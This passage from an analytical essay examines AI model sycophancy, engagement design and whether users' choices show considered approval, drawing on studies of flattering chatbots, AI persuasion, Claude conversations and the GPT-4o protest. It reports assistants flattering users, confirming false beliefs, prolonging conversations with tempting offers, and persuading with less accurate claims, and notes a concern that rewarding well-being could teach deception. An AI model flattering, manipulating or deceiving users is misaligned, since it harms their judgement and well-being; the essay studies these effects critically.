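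The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported what the user already leaned towards. Yet it drew people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made people's answers more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who made forecasts beforehand, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push the two groups further apart.

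Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it raised points people had overlooked, even while it flattered them. The more flattering version supports this explanation. About 77 percent of the points it raised favoured the user's side, and it had almost no effect on the gap. So flattery made the advice less useful, but at present levels the information outweighed it. They did not test a chatbot less flattering than today's. If the trend between their two versions held at lower levels of flattery, a chatbot that raised equal numbers of points for each side would narrow the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations, which suggests that users may already be missing some of the benefit.

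Their results on demand bear most directly on competition. People found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. When they could choose whether to keep the same chatbot for a later task, they kept it about 65 percent of the time, and 1.5 percentage points less often if it was the more flattering one. That difference is small and not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it gives no support to the idea that developers can win users by flattering them more. The choice of model made a larger difference, as people kept the newer GPT-5.2 over 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

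To see whether the market as a whole was becoming more flattering, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model supported the user's leaning more than it opposed it, and on average the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Even if it kept rising at the same rate, models would need about ten years to reach the level of the more flattering chatbot.

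A race towards ever greater flattery would look different. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled on the amount of flattery users like. If most people want an assistant that is mostly on their side, this fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that participants preferred flattery to constant criticism. In that case, competition holds sycophancy steady above zero. A user who wanted no sycophancy would have found no suitable assistant among the 54, and the guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved does not protect her from a bias that all developers share.

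People in the study chose between a lottery ticket and a sure payment, which does not involve their pride the way a quarrel with a sister does. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved. A conversation of under four minutes also cannot show what months of encouragement would do, and the comparison of 54 models counts arguments only in the first reply.

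### Users who notice, and developers who compete on candour

If enough users disliked flattery, a developer could win them by offering less of it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from ChatGPT's main Reddit forum in the second half of 2025. Some users tested for flattery by proposing a deliberately bad business idea to see whether ChatGPT would object. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, and some reported that these criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. One user complained that every answer to a technical question opened with a compliment.

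These users compared the products, as the discipline claim requires. But many of the responses that Noshin and colleagues describe are attempts to fix ChatGPT rather than leave it, such as telling it to play a stern critic. The study did not track whether people cancelled. It also found that some users wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation, and some of them said it gave them comfort they had nowhere else. The forum users had chosen to write about ChatGPT, so they probably notice more than the typical user.

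OpenAI has faced both kinds of demand. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. Many users found the new model cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI restored the older model for paying users within days and then made GPT-5 warmer, saying that its tests showed no return of sycophancy. Warmth differs from flattery, but a developer may struggle to tell from complaints which one users miss.

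Anthropic has tried to attract users by refusing advertising. In February 2026, it announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements. It argued that advertising would give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also ran television commercials mocking the idea of an assistant interrupting its advice with a sales pitch. Zou's respondents said they would pay to avoid sponsored answers, so there is some demand for an assistant without advertisements. Users can also check the pledge easily, because they would see any advertisements. However, Anthropic left itself room to reconsider, and it still earns more from subscribers who stay.

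Candour is harder to sell because it is a credence quality, meaning that users can't easily judge it even after using the assistant, so any developer can claim to offer it. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one widely available, optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, with a choice of roles such as a coach who challenges them. A developer could add such a mode without imposing it on people who want comfort, but it would mostly reach people who already suspect that their assistant is too kind to them.

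## Would users endorse on reflection what they choose?

Users may wish they used an assistant less even if it won them over without flattering them, trapping them or hiding anything. Economists call the preferences they infer from people's choices revealed preferences. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person would still give after being informed and thinking it over. The argument from user choice treats revealed preferences as evidence of reflective endorsement, but people often choose things they don't endorse.

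### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of the gap between choosing something and endorsing it in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He argued that people have desires about their own desires. He imagines two addicts who crave a drug equally. One hates the craving and wants not to act on it, while the other is glad of it and would try to revive it if it faded. A third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and never considers which one he wants to act on.

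Three people who open ChatGPT every night to go over a quarrel with a sister could differ in the same way. One wishes she could stop, another thinks the habit is good for her, and the third has never thought about it. Their usage records and monthly payments look the same, but only the second endorses what she does.

Other philosophers and economists ask what a person would want if they knew more. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from the "true" preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and milk will make him worse. A better-informed version of him would want him to drink water instead.

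The two tests can have different results. A novelist who is glad to have an assistant that praises her chapters passes Frankfurt's test, but she fails Harsanyi's if she would want a harsher reader once she knew the praise was inflated. A man who knows exactly what late-night chatting does to his sleep, and hates that he keeps doing it, fails Frankfurt's test even though he isn't missing any information.

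If users' choices fail either test, the narrow consent claim still holds, since a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke has still agreed to buy the cigarettes. But the failure would undermine the larger argument from user choice, which treats widely chosen values as ones that people accept.

### When longer conversations are worse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a well-meaning company can mistake use for satisfaction. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

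In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and only the second one's benefit counts. They had social media in mind, but the model also fits a conversation with an assistant. While the user still has something to gain, each exchange is worth *v* to her, and she gives up *W* by not spending the time elsewhere. After each exchange, the probability that she still has something to gain is *q*. Once she has nothing more to gain, her impulsive self may still carry her into another exchange, with probability *p*. Her average net benefit from a visit, *S*, and the average number of exchanges, *T*, are then

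$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the useful part of the conversation, and the second covers the part she would rather have skipped. She doesn't open the assistant if *S* would be negative.

Imagine two assistants, with *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.75. Assistant A stops after answering. Assistant B gives equally good answers but ends each one with a tempting offer, which sets *p* at 0.6.

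| Assistant | Exchanges per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.5 |

People talk to B 38 percent longer but get a quarter of the benefit. If B's developer makes the offers more tempting, conversations lengthen to 6 exchanges, where the benefit reaches zero. If the offers become any more tempting, the user quits abruptly, and the developer will not know why because it has seen only rising use until then.

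Longer conversations can also be a good sign. Suppose a third assistant's answers are so interesting that they raise *v* to 2 and *p* to 0.5. Its visits last 5 exchanges and bring a net benefit of 3, more than A's. A developer who sees only the length of conversations would rank B first, even though B is worse than A and the third assistant is better.

In the model, a user's choice of assistant is better evidence of what benefits her than her usage data. Her forward-looking self decides whether to open an assistant, so if she had both A and B on her phone, she would open A, provided she could estimate how much each one benefits her. If B were her only option, she would use it, because a benefit of 0.5 is better than nothing. Competition therefore helps her if developers compete for visits, but not if they treat time spent as a sign of satisfaction.

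It is debatable whether only the forward-looking self's benefit should count. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so something more is needed to show that it represents the whole person. Someone who enjoys an hour of idle chat with Gemini and later disapproves of it may be showing good judgment or may just be prudish.

### What people say about the feeds they scroll

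Social media offers the best evidence that people use things they do not endorse. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which chose posts likely to attract clicks, replies and other engagement, showed people more emotional posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Users reported that these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the algorithm's political posts to the chronological ones.

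Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with them. Asking people what they want therefore removes one distortion but can introduce another, because a user who asks for posts that agree with her may not have thought about whether she should.

The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a different kind of gap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 and $10 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user was therefore $28 worse off using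 it, and would have been $87 worse off as the only one not using it. Staying on the apps was a sensible choice while others used them, not an impulsive or misinformed one, even though users on average would have preferred that nobody did.

Assistants depend less than TikTok on other people's presence, since Claude is equally useful to someone whose friends have never heard of it. But a student may use one mainly because her classmates do and the teacher grades them against each other. Such pressure affects how to read Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that half of American users would give up AI tools for a month for about $11. Like the $59 for TikTok, that figure measures what one person would lose by stopping alone, not whether users are glad the tools exist.

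### Ratings and regret

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could weaken a user's own judgement. In some, Claude might distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming that neighbours were spying on them. In others, users asked Claude to make moral judgements for them, or sent partners and relatives unedited messages that Claude had written.

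Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent. Users mostly sought this out, asking "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and accepting the answer.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken judgement got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. However, people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

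Anthropic says the pattern reversed when users appeared to have acted on what Claude gave them. This doesn't show that people changed their minds, because nobody asked them for a second rating. The lower ratings came from other conversations, in which users showed signs of having delegated a moral judgement or an action to Claude in a way that went against their own values. The researchers identified many of these conversations by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", so low ratings are to be expected almost by definition.

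The exception is more informative. Users' ratings stayed above average when they had taken on false beliefs and seemed to act on them, some by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. Users can't regret a mistake they haven't noticed in the way they can regret a message that went badly.

A developer need not train its model directly on these ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how likely Claude was to do so. The scoring model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did not correct for it either.

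Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also reflect a lasting human wish to defer. On reflection, some people would endorse leaving certain decisions to an adviser they trust, as many do with a doctor or a priest.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

A single rating can't show how approval changes with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking with some participants, and more formal and distant with others.

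In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the distant ones. They found both equally helpful throughout. The first-session ratings, which resemble those that developers collect, therefore overstated how much people would like the warmth later.

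But people who had the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who had the distant versions, and their sadness grew faster over the month. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a distant one, an estimated one more person followed this pattern. Warmth brought no measurable benefit to emotional health or social life.

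Growing attachment alone would not be worrying, since friendships also lose their novelty as they deepen. But Kirk and colleagues point out that participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and that the decline was faster with the warm versions. The study assigned people to a model and paid them to keep talking to it, so it doesn't show whether they would have switched. People were most attracted to a moderate level of warmth, only a little above that of a typical model released in 2025, and the most extreme warmth put them off.

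Wanting and liking moved in opposite directions, which is awkward for the argument from user choice. A developer that measures whether people come back will record the wanting, but the participants' reports suggest that they were getting less out of what they came back for.

### An assistant that changes its judges

An assistant can also influence the standards by which its users judge it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly leading models can move opinion when instructed to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and earned bonuses for success.

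The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

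The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A user it persuades may therefore know more than before. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg et al. found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

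These experiments measured what models do under instruction, not what ChatGPT does when someone asks about housing policy. They still create a problem for anyone who wants to test an assistant's values by asking its users. Suppose researchers randomly assigned one group to a blunt assistant and another to a deferential one, and after a year 80 percent of each group approved of its own. Each figure alone would look like strong endorsement, but together they would mostly show that people come to approve of what they are used to.

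Customs also shape the people who judge them, and Hayek was right that a taste is no worse for being acquired. But he also assumed that people would meet rival influences, and a user alone with one assistant meets fewer of them.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a hard case. After GPT-5 replaced it, users protested, some of them writing of grief, and OpenAI brought it back in August 2025. In late January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. It retired the model that day despite further protests.

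The protesters were not wantons in Frankfurt's sense. They had used both models, could say what they missed, and argued for it in public. OpenAI reported that some wanted more time to move creative work to a new model and that others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Huiqian Lai (2026), who analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign, found both reliance on GPT-4o for work and attachment to it as a companion. Lai also found that losing the choice itself angered people and helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

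There are also reasons to doubt that they would have endorsed their preference on reflection. GPT-4o's flattery had embarrassed OpenAI that April. Results from Kirk and colleagues suggest that distress at losing an assistant can grow while enjoyment of it fades, so the strength of the protest is weak evidence of how much good the model did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that August that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term well-being, or if someone wanted to use it less and felt unable to. The first concern is roughly Harsanyi's, and the second is roughly Frankfurt's.

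The protest could have expressed both attachment and endorsement. A widower who keeps his late wife's dog is attached to it, and he would also approve of the attachment if asked. Some GPT-4o users probably felt the same way, having read about the flattery and decided that they wanted the company anyway. Others may have been closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, attached to the model but wishing they were not. Petitions and cancelled subscriptions could not distinguish the two groups, so OpenAI would have had to ask users.

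The figure of 0.1 percent is also inconclusive. Free users could not select GPT-4o, so if one user in twenty paid, the figure would correspond to about 2 percent of those with the option. Many people may have got over losing GPT-4o, or found GPT-5's warmer successors good enough, which would suggest that their original distress overstated their need for it. But people also gradually give in to a default, and those who still chose GPT-4o six months later had the strongest claim to a considered preference, though they had the least influence on the decision.

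### Who can say what people would want?

A defender of user choice may answer that nobody can know what others would want on reflection. Pretending to know is indeed risky. *Who's in Charge?* used the developer's own AI model to decide which conversations threatened users' judgement, although human raters mostly agreed with it where the researchers compared them. Philosophers have also doubted that the ideal of full information makes sense. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who had absorbed every fact and experience might be so unlike the original that her advice would carry no special authority.

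This is a strong reason against letting a company or a regulator overrule users, but it doesn't make users' choices evidence of approval. The students who wanted TikTok gone were speaking for themselves, as is anyone who says she wants to use an assistant less. If nobody can tell what users would endorse, we can't infer it from their subscriptions either.

Another reply is that people seldom reflect on the customs they inherit or the candidates they vote for. Most people who shake hands have never considered other greetings, and many voters choose by habit or by a candidate's face. It would therefore be a double standard to demand reflection only of ChatGPT's users.

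The reply refutes the claim that an unreflective choice counts for nothing. But an election binds people because they share a procedure that gives everyone an equal say and lets them reverse the result, not because of the quality of each ballot. Buying involves no such procedure, so the case that assistants' values are legitimate depends more on what each choice expresses. Unreflective choices also differ from choices that people already regret. Someone who has never thought about handshakes would probably approve of them if asked, but many TikTok users disapproved of TikTok when Bursztyn and colleagues asked them.

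The most promising reply is that people learn. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users abandon a product once they expect it to do them more harm than good. Kirk and colleagues found that people tired of excessive warmth without anyone warning them. A user who loses a friend over a message Claude wrote for her will probably write the next one herself.

This kind of learning does little when users can't judge a quality even after using an assistant, or when they hold false beliefs, like the Claude users who acted on such beliefs and kept giving high ratings. People can also learn that a habit is bad for them and still keep it, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does.

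### Measuring considered approval

Developers could try to measure directly what users approve of on reflection. In their proposal for a well-being mode, Anderson and colleagues suggest asking users who opt in, days or weeks after a conversation, how things turned out. Researchers could add established questionnaires on life satisfaction. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models and later, if the answers proved reliable, to train them.

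Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's silence means a lack of interest. "They're probably just busy" is reasonable comfort the first time, and the user may rate the answer well every time. But repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship. A rating given at the end of those weeks could reflect this.

Training on such ratings is harder than collecting them, because one rating has to cover perhaps fifty answers. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to do it, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. The second trains another model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations and favours those that ended in less regret.

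The results of a follow-up survey also depend on who replies. Suppose 1,000 users acted on an assistant's advice and 100 of them, or 10 percent, regret it. If a tenth of the satisfied users and a fifth of the regretful ones reply, 18 percent of replies will report regret. If only a twentieth of the regretful users reply, perhaps because the others have stopped using the assistant, the figure falls to 5 percent. Anderson and colleagues accept that the data would be noisy and would raise privacy concerns, but answer that developers already train on measures of engagement that nobody audits.

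The wording of the question matters as much. After four weeks with a warm AI, participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues would have answered favourably if asked whether they wanted more companionship, and less favourably if asked how engaging the AI was. A developer that asked "Do you want to keep this assistant?" a month later would be measuring attachment but could call it considered approval.

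Kazeev and Phan warn that rewarding an assistant for improving users' lives might also teach it to deceive them, because people stay motivated partly through inflated views of their own abilities and prospects. It might exaggerate how well a medicine works because confident patients take their pills, and users might well report later that the advice had helped. Kazeev and Phan therefore argue that an assistant must stay honest even when deception would produce a better result. They also discuss an easier version of the informed-preference test, which asks users what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider it an improvement on ordinary ratings, though users' existing beliefs can still distort the answers.

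*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) rejects preferences as the thing to measure. It argues that a ranking of options records what people chose but not why, so it mixes values with impulses, fads, social pressure and addiction. Economists have tried to clean up preferences by correcting for bias or leaving out choices made under addiction, but someone still has to decide what counts as a bias or an addiction, and a ranking doesn't contain the answer. The paper also criticises written documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec for naming values without settling what a value is.

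The proposed "thick models of value" would record what people care about together with their reasons. An assistant using one might infer that a user who asks about health wants energy and joy, not the longest possible life. It would also distinguish changes of mind that a person would endorse after deliberation from those caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Proponents compare such a model to a grammar, which constrains what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. They say the whole approach, which covers AI systems, markets and regulators, is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

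Edelman and colleagues correctly identify what usage data leave out, but someone still has to decide what counts as a value. They list love as a value most people would recognise as legitimate, and addiction as a signal to filter out. If a GPT-4o user says that she loved the model, a sceptical engineer might classify her attachment as addiction. A thick model would at least record her reasons, so that she could dispute the classification, but only if the developer let her see it.
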